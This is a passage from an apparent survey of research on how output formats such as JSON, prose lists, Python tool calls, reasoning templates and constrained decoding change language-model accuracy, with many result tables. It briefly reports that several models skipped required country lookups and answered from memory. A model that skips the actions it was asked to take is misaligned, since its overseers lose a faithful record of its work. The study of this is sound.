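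A fairer test would have compared prose with a JSON object that marked every tool true or false. Without that control, the checklist rather than the prose could account for most of the gain. The shorter input may also have helped. The prose version used 31% fewer tokens overall, but the JSON version included the tool descriptions in both the prompt and the function list, so not all of the saving came from the format.

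*Heard Enough to Act* (2026) offers some evidence, from spoken dialogue, for writing the tool call in a separate step. It trained a speech model to emit JSON calls, and 17.3% of them were exactly right. When a separate model built the call from the speech model's transcription, 53.6% were right. The speech model named the correct tool 23% of the time, compared with 83% for the separate model. However, the separate model had 30 billion parameters, and its own ability may account for much of the improvement.

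### The replication on 14 models

Somma, Plante and Premji repeated the comparison with their own software in January and February 2026 and reported the results that July in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*. Over 8,560 trials on 14 models, prose scored 62.3% and JSON 47.4%. Prose did better on 11 of the models. It produced 51 technical errors, compared with 755 for JSON.

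Two models produced 627 of the JSON errors. Mistral 7B, which had no built-in support for tool calls, failed every time, and a Qwen model failed on 307 of 320 attempts. Somma and colleagues scored both as zero with JSON. That is reasonable for a developer deciding whether a system works, but it gives little evidence of how JSON affects a model's choices. Across the other 12 models, weighted equally, prose outscored JSON by an average of about 8.5 points.

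Results for the same model also changed greatly between the two studies. Accuracy is in percent:

| Model | JSON, 2025 | Prose, 2025 | JSON, 2026 | Prose, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 94 | 19 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 78 | 95 | 70 | 90 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 92 | 80 | 82 |
| GPT-5 nano | 72 | 82 | 59 | 79 |
| Kimi K2 | 40 | 90 | 68 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 95 | 82 | 48 |

Kimi's 50-point gain from prose disappeared. Claude's gain grew from 9 points to 43 because its JSON score fell sharply. Gemini did much better with JSON the second time, although it completed only six of the eight conditions. Since the scenarios and messages were the same, these swings probably come mostly from the software connecting each model to its tools. Somma and colleagues confirm that a prose list often works better than an existing JSON interface, particularly a poor one, but they don't isolate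 the effect of writing in prose.

Chen, Chen and Kong (2026), in *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, reached a similar conclusion about instructions that improve function-calling scores. After rescoring answers and controlling for format, they attributed several of the gains to a better match with the interface rather than to a transferable skill.

### Calls written as Python

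Most current models can write programs, so an agent could also call its tools from a Python script. A script can store results, do arithmetic and repeat a call in a loop. With JSON calls, the model has to do this work itself between calls.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues) compared JSON and Python tool calls on 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2026. It used 309 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, plus special sets for long chains of calls and large numbers of independent calls. Python matched or beat JSON on 11 models. Those 11 gained an average of 4.3 points, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 each. But the other three lost so much that the average over all 14 was 77.0% with Python and 78.6% with JSON.

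The three were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, which lost 19.8 to 26.9 points. They often wrote the two characters "\n" where the script needed a line break, which crashed the script. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that success with code depends on a model's generation. That fits GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4-mini is newer than GPT-5 nano, which didn't have the problem. The models also had to put each script inside a command to another tool, and such commands usually require special encoding for line breaks. The failures may therefore have had more to do with this wrapper than with writing Python.

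For chains of 12 or more calls, Patel and colleagues report an 18.8-point advantage for Python. One of their shorter tasks shows where it might come from. The agent must find the circumference of a circle with radius 7, then use it as the side of a square and find the perimeter. Simplified, the script is:

```
first = circumference(radius=7)
side = 2 * math.pi * 7
second = square_perimeter(side=side)
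```

The functions in this test only return their own arguments, so they don't calculate the circumference. Python does the multiplication in the script, but with JSON the model has to work out 43.98 without a calculator, and a long chain gives it more chances to make a mistake. The 18.8 points may therefore come as much from being able to calculate in Python as from writing calls in code.

Also, only ten of the 52 tasks had long chains of 13 calls or more. Across all 52 tasks, the 14 models averaged 87.9% with JSON and 85.3% with Python, and seven of them did worse with Python. GPT-4.1 fell from 98.1% with JSON to 40.4% with Python because of its line breaks, but Claude Haiku 4.5 also fell, from 88.5% to 73.1%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 80.8% to 96.2%.

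*Simulate to Generalize* (2026) provides evidence from longer tasks in which agents had to process what the tools returned. Its JSON agents could make only one call per step and couldn't do any computation between calls. Among the attempts the researchers discarded, 25.76% of the JSON ones had run out of steps, compared with 0.02% of the Python ones. These are shares of failed attempts, so they don't show which format succeeded more often, but they support the idea that agents need many more steps to carry out the same procedure in JSON.

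Accuracy can also fall when a task needs many independent calls. Claude Sonnet 5 made every required JSON call on tasks that needed up to 70. At 72 calls its accuracy was 75%, and at 100 it was zero with JSON but 100% with Python. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 JSON calls, so the limit isn't a general property of JSON. Patel and colleagues suspect the cause is how Anthropic's models write parallel calls. A limit on output length could produce an equally sharp drop, since each JSON call adds text, while a Python loop can make more calls without getting longer.

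Adding irrelevant functions to the list, up to a total of 128, lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points with JSON and raised it by 5.5 points with Python. Python had started lower, and with the long list it still averaged 78.1%, compared with 81.3% for JSON.

### What a reader can check in each form

JSON calls are the easiest to inspect one at a time. Each shows the function and its final arguments, and software can check the call or ask a person to approve it before it runs. But a call doesn't show why the agent made it, and forcing the model to make a call can prevent it from adding an explanation.

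The prose list also records the tools that the model rejected. In the mental health scenario, one tool handles signs of self-harm. If the model overlooks such signs, the prose list shows a NO beside that tool, which a reader can question. The JSON log has no entry for the same mistake. The line of thinking above the list may help too, but Johnson and colleagues didn't test whether it reflected how the model chose. They also didn't test the arguments passed to tools, which the calendar assistant got wrong when it booked a half-hour meeting for three hours.

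A Python script shows how one value leads to the next, as in the circle example, and a reader who knows the language can check the whole procedure at once. But the text may not show which calls the agent will make. One line in a loop might make a hundred calls, with arguments that depend on earlier results. To approve individual actions, a supervisor would need software that intercepts them while the script runs.

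The record of executed calls matters even when the final answer is right. Patel and colleagues asked models to look up the populations of many countries and name the three most populous. Several models skipped the lookups and named the correct three from memory.

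## Templates that dictate the steps of reasoning

A template can determine what a model works out and in what order, as the four numbered lines in the booking example do, whereas most of the requirements discussed so far govern how the model writes its reasoning down. Working clue by clue helped Nemotron with logic puzzles, while a fixed opening phrase had mixed effects. More detailed templates have also produced both gains and losses.

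### A template for comparing two patches

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, March 2026) tested templates for agents that analyze software without running it. In the main task, the agent had to decide whether two patches (edits to a program) would give the same results on the program's tests. It could search and read the program's files.

The plain prompt asked for an answer and left the reasoning to the agent. The template, which Ugare and Chandra call semi-formal reasoning, required the agent to state premises about what each patch changes and what the tests check, then trace what each test would do under each patch, and finally draw a formal conclusion from a definition of equivalence. To answer "not equivalent", the agent had to name a test whose result differed between the patches.

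One pair of patches came from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The task was to print the last two digits of years before 1000:

```
Patch 1:  format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
Patch 2:  '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

For the year 476, both seem to give "76", and the plain agent called them equivalent. With the template, the agent looked up `format` and found that this file defines its own function with that name. Python uses that function instead of the built-in one, and it needs a full date. In simplified form, the completed template was:

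```
Definition  Equivalent = every test has the same result under both patches
Premise 1   Patch 1 pads the year with format() and keeps two digits
Premise 2   Patch 2 keeps the remainder after dividing by 100
Premise 3   A test prints the year 476
Trace 1     format() is defined in dateformat.py, line 340. It needs
            a date but receives a number -> error -> test FAILS
Trace 2     476 % 100 = 76 -> prints "76" -> test PASSES
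Conclusion  The results differ -> NOT equivalent
```

The template doesn't mention functions with duplicate names. The agent using it found this one because it had to follow the test through the code, whereas the plain agent assumed `format` did what it usually does.

Ugare and Chandra also wrote templates for answering questions about code and for fault localization, which means finding the lines responsible for a failed test. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5:

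| Task | Model | Examples | Plain agent (%) | Template (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult pairs of patches | Opus | 170 | 78.2 | 88.8 | 10 → 28 |
| Patch against a reference solution | Opus | 200 | 87.0 | 93.0 | 20 → 38 |
| Patch against a reference solution | Sonnet | 200 | 84.5 | 91.5 | 21 → 43 |
| Questions about code | Opus | 15 | 78.3 | 87.0 | 11 → 20 |
| Questions about code | Sonnet | 15 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 18 → 25 |
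| Fault localization, smaller programs | Opus | 43 | 60.5 | 72.1 | Not reported |
| Fault localization, wider sample | Opus | 90 | 43.3 | 47.8 | Not reported |
| Fault localization, wider sample | Sonnet | 90 | 31.1 | 30.0 | Not reported |

The fault localization scores are the share of bugs for which the agent's top five guesses covered every faulty region.

Ugare and Chandra report gains of 5 to 12 points across the three tasks. Opus's results match that range, but Sonnet showed a clear gain only on patches. Some of the samples are also small. The largest gain, on fault localization, came from locating five more bugs out of 43.

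The template made the agent take 1.4 to 2.8 times as many steps. No plain agent was told to investigate for as long, so the extra reading may account for some of the gain. But more reading alone doesn't always help. When Opus compared patches with a reference solution, it scored 86.0% in a single call without opening any files and only 87.0% as a plain agent that could explore them.

Most of the gain came from pairs whose patches were equivalent, so the Django example is also not typical. On the difficult pairs, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0% when the patches were equivalent, but only from 78.6% to 82.9% when they weren't. Those percentages fit 100 equivalent pairs and 70 others, so the template corrected a net 15 false alarms and caught three more real differences.

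A completed template can also make a wrong answer look well supported. In one question, Opus had to decide whether a program needed to check for an empty directory name. It traced five functions, found a case where the name could be empty, and concluded that the check was necessary, but it missed that later code already handled that case. Ugare and Chandra designed the template to be easier for a person to check than an agent's full record, but they scored only the final answers and did not measure how easily a reader would spot a gap like this.

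### The same template on other models

In October 2026, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, tried the same approach on a related task, predicting whether a single patch would pass its tests. They compared a plain agent, an agent with a template in the style of Ugare and Chandra, and a system of their own in which separate software managed the evidence. Half of the 128 patches were bad, so accepting every patch would score 50%. Accuracy is in percent:

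| Model | Plain agent | Template | Managed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| GLM-5 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 63.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 54.7 | 51.6 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 6.2 | 4.7 | 42.7 |

Qwen scored low mostly because it often gave no verdict, which counted as wrong. The template alone slightly lowered every model's accuracy here but raised it by 0.5 to 3.5 points on a second set of 200 patches. He and colleagues ran these two conditions only once, so the differences may be due to chance. Neither set shows the 10-point gain that Opus 4.5 had shown, though the task and the models were different.

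In the managed version, the agent submits each finding as a separate record. The software stores the record, checks that any line of code cited in it exists, and shows the agent which parts of the template are still empty. The software also rejects a verdict of "accepted" if any recorded test outcome is a failure. This makes it harder for the agent to fill in the template and then ignore what it wrote there.

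A fault localization test with GLM-5 separated the effect of the template's wording from the effect of this software. A bug earned full credit if the agent's first guess was right, half if the second was, and so on. GLM-5 averaged 0.32 as a plain agent and 0.24 with the template. When the software stored the findings and showed what was missing, the average rose to 0.60 with the template's text unchanged. Having software keep track of the evidence evidently mattered more for this task than having the template ask for it.

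A reader can also use the stored records to recheck the verdict without running the model again. But the software can only check that a cited line exists, not that it supports the agent's claim.

In *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found that requiring agents to trace code helped them fix bugs. Their system, DeskCheck, makes an agent work through the code with specific inputs when it looks for the fault, checks its patch and chooses tests. On 731 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, the share solved rose from 54.7% to 65.3% for MiniMax M3, from 53.1% to 59.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 42.8% to 51.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Total token use rose by about 8%.

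In one problem, a function had to recognize library items that weren't books. A plain agent tested its patch with "DVD" but not "dvd", and the patch failed on the lowercase input. DeskCheck solved it after listing varied inputs and the result each should give. DeskCheck also divides the work among agents with separate contexts, so tracing may not explain the whole gain. But the share of problems solved rose steadily from 53% to 68% as Liu and colleagues added the reasoning steps one stage at a time, which suggests that tracing matters.

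### Five permitted diagnoses

*From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, April 2026) tested whether a fixed list of error types would help Qwen3 8B correct itself. The questions required the model to combine facts from two paragraphs mixed in with eight irrelevant ones. After each wrong answer, the model diagnosed its mistake, read the diagnosis and tried again, for up to five attempts.

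In the baseline, the model wrote the diagnosis in free text. In the other condition, a mask allowed only a JSON object with an error type and a correction rule. The five permitted types were looking in the wrong place, failing to connect two facts, inventing a fact, drawing a wrong inference, and giving a correct answer in the wrong format. The model had to name only the first serious error.

Zhou hoped that this would prevent "hallucination snowballing", in which a model defends an early mistake with more false statements, but accuracy on 100 questions fell from 50% to 38%. With the schema, 23 answers changed from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right (p = 0.059), which only suggests that the schema did harm. In the first round, 96 of the 100 diagnoses blamed the format, and in 58 cases the model repeated that diagnosis on every attempt. Zhou calls this "structure snowballing", in which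 the model keeps correcting the form of its answer and never reaches the underlying error.

Zhou's explanation is that satisfying the schema used up capacity the model needed for reasoning, but the experiment didn't measure this. The main evidence is that answers that changed from right to wrong averaged about 4,000 tokens, while those that stayed right averaged 2,850. Harder questions could produce the same pattern. Zhou also suggests that the model's attention shifted toward syntax, but didn't measure attention.

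Many of the formatting diagnoses may have been correct. The scoring program compared text strings, so it rejected "Three" when the expected answer was "three centuries". The schema helped in that case, because the model diagnosed a format error, added the missing word and passed. In free text, the model also identified the wording as the problem but answered "Three" again.

Another printed example suggests that truncation and scoring errors also played a part. The question was which band has more members, Lawson or American Music Club. In the free-text run, the first attempt stopped mid-sentence without an answer, which the experiment's limit of 1,024 tokens would explain. In the schema run, the first diagnosis was that the model had given no valid final answer, which may have been true, again because of truncation. The model's second attempt correctly answered "Lawson" but was logged as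 a failure. The next diagnosis steered it toward the wrong band, but the model answered "Lawson" again and was marked correct.

Zhou acknowledges that most of the failures were superficial errors, a result of strict string matching. The choice of questions also complicates the comparison, because Zhou selected 55 that the baseline had eventually solved and 45 that it had never solved. A second free-text run would probably have changed some of those outcomes, so the schema may not be responsible for all 34 changes.

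Even if the loss is real, the experiment can't isolate its cause, because the list of categories, the mask and the lack of space for reasoning before the diagnosis were all introduced together.

### Separating exploration from its outcome

Training can make a template part of a model's usual way of reasoning. In July 2026, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, trained models to alternate between a "try" block for rough work and an "outcome" block for its conclusion. Applied to the calendar task, one pair might be:

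```
TRY      The call starts at 14:00 and runs 45 minutes, so it ends at 14:45.
         Wait, should there be a break? "Straight after" means no.
OUTCOME  Leo's meeting starts at 14:45.
```

Sarwar and colleagues built their training data from a million existing solutions to mathematics problems. Software split each solution wherever words such as "Wait" or "Hmm" suggested a new step, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a short outcome for each piece. The researchers fine-tuned two models on the restructured solutions and, as a baseline, on the originals.

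Across seven mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose 2.6 percentage points for Llama-Nemotron 8B, from 71.0% to 73.6%, and 5.1 points for a version of Qwen2.5 7B, from 63.6% to 68.7%. The reported gains of 3.66% and 8.08% are relative. About 90% of Qwen's gain came from two short competition tests, on which it solved 11 more problems in total. Its average on the other five benchmarks rose by only 0.7 points.

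The outcome blocks also made the models write more, and extra text might help by itself. To test this, Sarwar and colleagues replaced every token in the outcomes with a meaningless filler and trained Llama-Nemotron again. It averaged 72.2%, so nearly half of the gain remained without any written conclusions. The other 1.4 points may come from the conclusions, including whatever the model learned from the larger model's text, but a difference this small could also be chance. Structure can also shorten a trace. In *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025), a structured version cut the average reasoning on MATH-500 from 2,945 tokens to 1,577, with accuracy still above 92%.

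The tags also let software delete the rough work as the model goes along. Once Llama-Nemotron finished an outcome, the software removed the preceding "try" block from its context. The average block had 689 tokens and its outcome 103, so this saved about 85% of the space. Even after further training to work this way, the model's average accuracy fell from 73.6% to 67.2%, below the 71.0% of the model trained on ordinary solutions. Sarwar and colleagues suggest that some outcomes omitted something the model needed later, or that the software had split a step in the middle.

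The outcomes are a convenient summary for a reader, but they can't replace the deleted work. In the calendar example, the remaining line gives the start time but omits the addition and the decision about a break. Someone who doubts a conclusion can't see how the model reached it unless a developer has saved the deleted text elsewhere.

The model computes its internal representation of each outcome while it can still read the rough work, and it keeps that representation after the rough work is deleted. Later steps can therefore use information that doesn't appear in the remaining text, so a person reading the outcomes has less information than the model does.

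### What makes a template help or hurt

The results on code suggest that a template helps when it requires evidence the task depends on and the model would otherwise skip. Tracing a test leads the agent to open the file where `format` is defined. Zhou's schema required a label and a rule but no quotation from the paragraphs, so the model could complete it without rereading them. But requiring evidence isn't always enough, since the code template by itself did little in the tests by He and colleagues.

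A template can also do harm by excluding information. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, gave OpenAI models school mathematics problems with a rule against using common sense or outside knowledge. On the full set of 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 94.0% with the rules and 96.4% without them, a loss Khan attributes to overly literal readings. GPT-4o scored higher with the rules, 97% compared with 93% on 100 problems. In one of these, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-4o subtracted the absent guests twice under an ordinary step-by-step prompt, but not under the rules. GPT-4o's gain is weaker evidence than GPT-5's loss, because it was only four problems and the scoring program looked first for a "Final Answer" label that only the prompt with the rules requested.

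Free text within the steps also seems to matter, particularly before a decision. The code templates had fixed headings, but the agent could write as much as it needed under each one. The same approach can work inside JSON. *Attentive Reasoning Queries* (Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz, 2025) used a fixed JSON schema for customer service agents in which each field was a question about the task. A pizza shop might want its agent to offer a discount once but never to recommend pineapple, so the schema makes the model consider whether an instruction still applies and whether it has already carried it out. Agents using the schema succeeded in 90.2% of tests on 87 scenarios, compared with 86.1% with free reasoning and 81.5% without reasoning. The company behind the method ran the test on its own product, and the gain over free reasoning equals about four scenarios.

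Zhou's schema had a free-text field too, but it came after the error type, as in the JSON tests that put the answer first. The pruning experiment also suggests that written working matters, since the model lost 6.4 points when the software deleted the working and kept the conclusions. But free text does not always improve results, since Sonnet gained nothing on fault localization with the code template, which left plenty of room for it.

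Differences in capability explain less. Zhou tested only one model and suspects that 8 billion parameters are too few for a detailed diagnosis. Yet in *AstroMind* (2026), a benchmark on interpreting spacecraft behavior, three models of that size had to follow fixed steps and check their own work, and all three improved on at least some measures. Qwen3's typical numerical error fell from 5.0% to 1.6%, while its accuracy in judging intentions and threats changed by less than a point.

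Some models have trouble following a template. In *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates* (2025), models often chose tool calls better with a template than with free reasoning, but one model scored 77.3% with no reasoning, 73.3% with a template and 62.3% with free reasoning. Its outputs suggested that it had trouble with both the steps and the format.

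Stronger models don't consistently gain less, either. They did gain less in Khan's results, and the managed evidence in He and colleagues' study helped Opus 4.8 least. But in the DeskCheck experiment, the model with the highest baseline gained the most, and Opus 4.5 gained more from the code template than Sonnet 4.5 did on two of the three tasks.

None of these experiments varied the required evidence, the free text and the model separately. A simple test in Zhou's setup would keep the model, the mask and the five error types but add a field before the error type where the model must quote the sentence its answer depended on.

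## Reasoning freely first and formatting afterwards

A developer who needs JSON from a model can let it reason in free text and impose the structure only on what it writes afterwards. Several methods do this without changing the model's weights. In most tests they recover most of the lost accuracy, although some of the reported recovery has other causes.

### One equation, four routes

A model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 using a schema with a single answer field. When a mask made it fill in that field immediately, it answered 27 instead of 14.

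In two-pass formatting, the first call contains only the question. The model might write "2x − 1 = 27, so 2x = 28 and x = 14". The second call contains the question, that answer and the schema, and the model writes `{"answer": "14"}`.

With thinking enabled, a single call contains both the question and the schema. The model works out the answer, 14, in its separate reasoning, where no mask applies, and then writes the JSON.

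Trigger-based switching also takes one call, and the prompt doesn't need to mention JSON. The model writes freely until it produces a chosen token, such as the one that normally ends its reply. Instead of stopping there, the software turns on a mask that forces the model to write the JSON object, with its earlier reasoning still in context.

Draft-conditioned constrained decoding is two-pass formatting with a mask on the second pass. The model first writes a draft without constraints. Then the same model or a smaller one reads the question and the draft and writes the object under the mask.

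### How much accuracy returns

Lee and colleagues tried two-pass formatting and thinking on their six open-weight models. Compared with writing the formatted answer in one pass, two passes significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and lowered it in two. The average gain was 6.8 points. Thinking raised accuracy in 43 combinations and lowered it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points.

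The table gives the average difference from free form in points, calculated from each model's rounded figures. In the last column, thinking was also switched on for the free-form answers.

| Task | One pass | Two passes | One pass with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | −3.8 | +2.8 | +2.0 |
| MATH-500 | −7.2 | +1.0 | −0.7 |
| ZebraLogic | −4.0 | +1.8 | +1.2 |

On average, both methods removed all or nearly all of the format tax. But the 9.2-point gain overstates how much thinking helped with formatting, because thinking also improved many free-form answers. For example, Qwen3 32B's free-form score on MATH-500 rose from 84.4% to 93.7%. Thinking could also lower scores. Eight of the 11 losses were on the logic puzzles, where thinking lowered OLMo 3 7B's score from 69.3% to 51.7% even when no format was required, perhaps because some answers reached the 8,192-token limit.

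Two passes scored higher than free form on all three tasks, and by eight points for OLMo 3.1 32B on GPQA. A second call that only copied the answer could raise the score only if the scoring program had missed some correct free-form answers. Some of the gain probably comes from answers being easier to extract, and some may come from the second call changing the answer.

The second, formatting call can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. With two passes, Qwen3 8B scored 36 points below free form on the logic puzzles when the prompt gave it a LaTeX grammar without worked examples. It scored 4.5 points above free form when the prompt gave examples instead of the grammar. On GPQA, the second pass barely helped Nemotron, which scored eight points below free form with one pass and seven points below with two.

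Thinking works even though the model reads the format request before it starts. Lee and colleagues found that the length of the thinking on each question was similar with and without a required format (a correlation of 0.72), and that at most 3% of the sentences in the thinking mentioned the format. Similar length doesn't prove similar reasoning, since harder questions take more thinking with or without a format, but there is no sign that the model spent most of its thinking on the format.

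For open-ended writing, drafting in prose and then converting to the required format recovered only part of the lost quality. Qwen3 8B lost 13.7 points when it wrote LaTeX directly and 6.1 when it wrote prose first and converted it. With thinking enabled, Qwen3 8B still lost 11.9 points compared with free-form writing that also had thinking, and Qwen3 32B's loss grew from 6.8 to 8.4. A likely reason is that a model can work out a short answer in advance and copy it into a field, but it still has to write an essay inside the markup.

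### Delayed formatting in one reply

Fan tested a version that needs only a prompt. It tells the model to solve the problem in ordinary language and then, after a separator, to rewrite the solution as JSON. Scores are in percent on the hard mathematics problems:

| Model | Free form | Full schema | Free text, then JSON | Short schema, no free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 89.0 | 54.3 | 82.0 | 86.0 |
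| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 42.0 | 58.3 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6 | 37.4 | 56.7 | 47.1 |

Fan measures recovery as the gain over the full schema divided by the full schema's loss relative to free form. Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss and GPT-4o-mini recovered 87%. GPT-4o did better with the two-phase prompt than in free form, possibly because the prompt guided its work.

However, the JSON in the delayed version has only three main fields, for a restatement, a list of steps and the answer, while the full schema has about 25 kinds of field. The table's last column shows Fan's separate runs with a similarly short schema (approach, steps and answer) and no free reasoning beforehand. Haiku scored higher with this short schema than with delayed formatting, so its recovery may come entirely from the smaller schema. Raising the output limit also brought Haiku back to 84.0% with the full schema. GPT-4o-mini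 scored almost ten points higher with delayed formatting than with the short schema, so writing freely first probably helped it.

The benefit is clearer for function calls. GPT-4o-mini scored 10% when forced to make a call, but when it could reason in one round and submit its answer through a tool in the next, it scored 59%, one point below its free-form score.

### A recovery that could not fail

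Ray reports a complete recovery on the calendar task, but the result is not an independent test of delayed formatting. "Delayed packaging" scored 91.5%, the same as JSON requested in the prompt, with the same 183 correct meetings and the same errors. The scores had to match because a program took the JSON answers the model had already given and wrote them out again. The model did no free reasoning. Ray states that the result is derived from the earlier answers.

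In Ray's smaller test, four models scored 40.7% when they reasoned first and formatted the answer afterwards, compared with 36.5% when they used a schema with a rationale field. Each condition had about 400 answers, so the difference is only about 17 answers, and Ray treats the study as guidance for design.

### What a model can't compute without room to reason

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to leave room for reasoning. The argument applies to grammars that allow only a finite number of outputs, such as "yes" and "no". Under such a grammar, an output has at most N tokens, however long the question is. A circuit of fixed depth can compute each token, so a stack of N such circuits can compute the whole output, and the depth of the stack doesn't grow with the length of the question.

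Circuits like this can solve only a class of problems known as TC0. They can get wider as the question gets longer, up to a polynomial limit, but not deeper. Their gates can count (one might output 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1), which makes it easy to tally votes. But a long chain of steps that depend on each other often seems to need more depth.

For example, a model might have to decide whether a driver can get from one point to another on a map of one-way streets. The answer is one word, but finding it may require following a route whose length grows with the map. Unless TC0 equals the complexity class NL, which most researchers doubt, no model limited to that one word can solve the problem for maps of every size.

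To fix this, Banerjee and colleagues add a reasoning part to the grammar. If G is the original grammar for answers and R describes the reasoning, the augmented grammar is

$$G_a \rightarrow R\,G.$$

Every output then contains some reasoning followed by an answer that fits G. The paper proves that for any step-by-step computation, some transformer can write out the steps in R and then give the right answer. The proof constructs a special transformer for each computation, so it doesn't guarantee that an existing model will use the reasoning space well.

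The theorem fits the losses from answer-only schemas such as Ray's. It doesn't cover the schemas that Lee and colleagues used, because a free-text reasoning field allows infinitely many outputs. If a model reasons worse inside such a field, there must be another cause.

The implementation, also named CRANE, detects the double angle brackets that the model is prompted to put around each formula. An opening pair turns the mask on and a closing pair turns it off, so the model reasons in prose while its formulas follow the grammar.

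Banerjee and colleagues tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school problems with variables in place of numbers, and on FOLIO, where the model translates an argument into formal logic. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Task | Model | Masked throughout | Free reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| GSM-Symbolic | Llama 3.1 8B | 26 | 30 | 33 |
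| GSM-Symbolic | QwQ 32B | 38 | 43 | 46 |
| FOLIO | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4 | 32.0 | 46.3 |

CRANE scored highest with all nine models tested on GSM-Symbolic and all three tested on FOLIO. Its gains over masking on GSM-Symbolic probably come mostly from the extra reasoning, since Qwen2.5 Math averaged 27 tokens when masked and 159 with CRANE. Its gains over free reasoning partly reflect fewer syntax errors; on FOLIO, 43% of Llama's unmasked translations didn't compile, compared with 14% under CRANE. The free-form score is not an upper limit on these tasks, because they require a formal answer in every condition.

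### How a draft raises the feasible mass

Reddy and colleagues explain the benefit of a draft through the feasible mass α, the total probability that the model gives to tokens the schema allows. At each token, they measure how far the mask changes the model's probabilities as log(1/α). The sum over the whole output, averaged over possible outputs, is what they call the projection tax:

$$\text{projection tax} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{1}{\alpha(h_t)}\right].$$

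The change is log 100, or about 4.6, if the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.01, and about 0.1 if they have a total probability of 0.9. The schema determines which tokens are allowed, but their probabilities also depend on the preceding text. A model that has already solved the equation is more likely to begin a JSON object than one that has only been given the question.

Without a draft, the feasible mass in the equation example was close to zero for the first few tokens and stayed below 0.53 throughout. When the model reached the answer, it spread its probability over several numbers and assigned 0.46 to 27, which was wrong. With a draft, it assigned almost all the probability to 14.

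Low feasible mass isn't necessarily harmful. If the schema allows only an opening brace, forcing the brace doesn't choose between answers, although the unusual opening may affect what the model writes next. The draft also contains the solution, so the example can't separate the benefit of higher feasible mass from that of having worked out the problem.

Across six models and four sets of problems, drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%, counting only answers that were both valid and correct. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 49.4% to 73.9% for one with 1.5 billion. These gains are measured against ordinary masking, so they don't show how much of the format tax the method recovers.

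Lee and colleagues also masked the second pass in some runs, so their detailed results help fill that gap. On MATH-500 with JSON, a schema and worked examples in the prompt, the six models averaged 10.7 points below free form when they answered in one pass under a mask, and 0.9 points above it when they answered freely first and only the second pass was masked. Turning on the mask lowered the average by 2.4 points in one pass but by only 1.0 in the second of two, as the feasible-mass explanation predicts.

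### Switching at a trigger

In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let a model write freely until a trigger token switched on the JSON constraint. At first, the trigger could be either an opening brace or the token that ends a reply. But braces also occur in mathematical notation, so the constraint could switch on in the middle of the model's reasoning. Qwen3.5 9B scored 61.9% on GSM8K with both triggers and 93.4% with only the end-of-reply token.

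Nguyen and colleagues compared this version with masked JSON that had its own reasoning field, and with a two-stage method in which Qwen3 32B extracted the answer from the free text. Here is a selection of the scores, in percent, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Task | Model | JSON throughout | Two stages | Switch at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3.5 9B | 85.7 | 92.1 | 93.4 |
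| GSM8K | SmolLM3 3B | 46.7 | 81.8 | 83.0 |
| Last Letter | Qwen3 8B | 78.4 | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Last Letter | SmolLM3 3B | 13.9 | 54.2 | 65.3 |
| Shuffled Objects | Qwen3.5 2B | 61.7 | 52.3 | 50.5 |

Free reasoning usually did better. However, the prompts asked for a plain sentence containing the answer, which conflicted with a mask that required JSON from the start. This conflict may have exaggerated the mask's disadvantage.

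The two-stage and trigger methods share the same free reasoning, so any difference between them comes from how they produce the final answer. On Last Letter, models often put spaces or hyphens between the letters, which the scoring program counted as wrong. The trigger method's mask blocked those characters. SmolLM3's 11-point gain on that task therefore doesn't mean it reasoned better.

On GSM-Symbolic, the trigger method scored 59% with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 33% for CRANE. Nguyen and colleagues argue that CRANE's grammar prevents models from writing operations they need, such as rounding. But they took CRANE's score from the original paper, where a program had checked the formulas, whereas they marked their own results by hand and accepted different kinds of division and rounding as equivalent. An unknown part of the 26-point gap therefore comes from more lenient scoring.

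### What each method costs and preserves

| Method | Calls | Added cost | What a reader can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pass formatting | 2 | Roughly twice the tokens, plus the delay of another call | The free answer and the formatted copy |
| Thinking | 1 | The thinking tokens and the time to write them | The formatted copy, and the thinking if the provider shows it |
| Fan's two-phase prompt | 1 | The solution written twice | Both versions in one reply |
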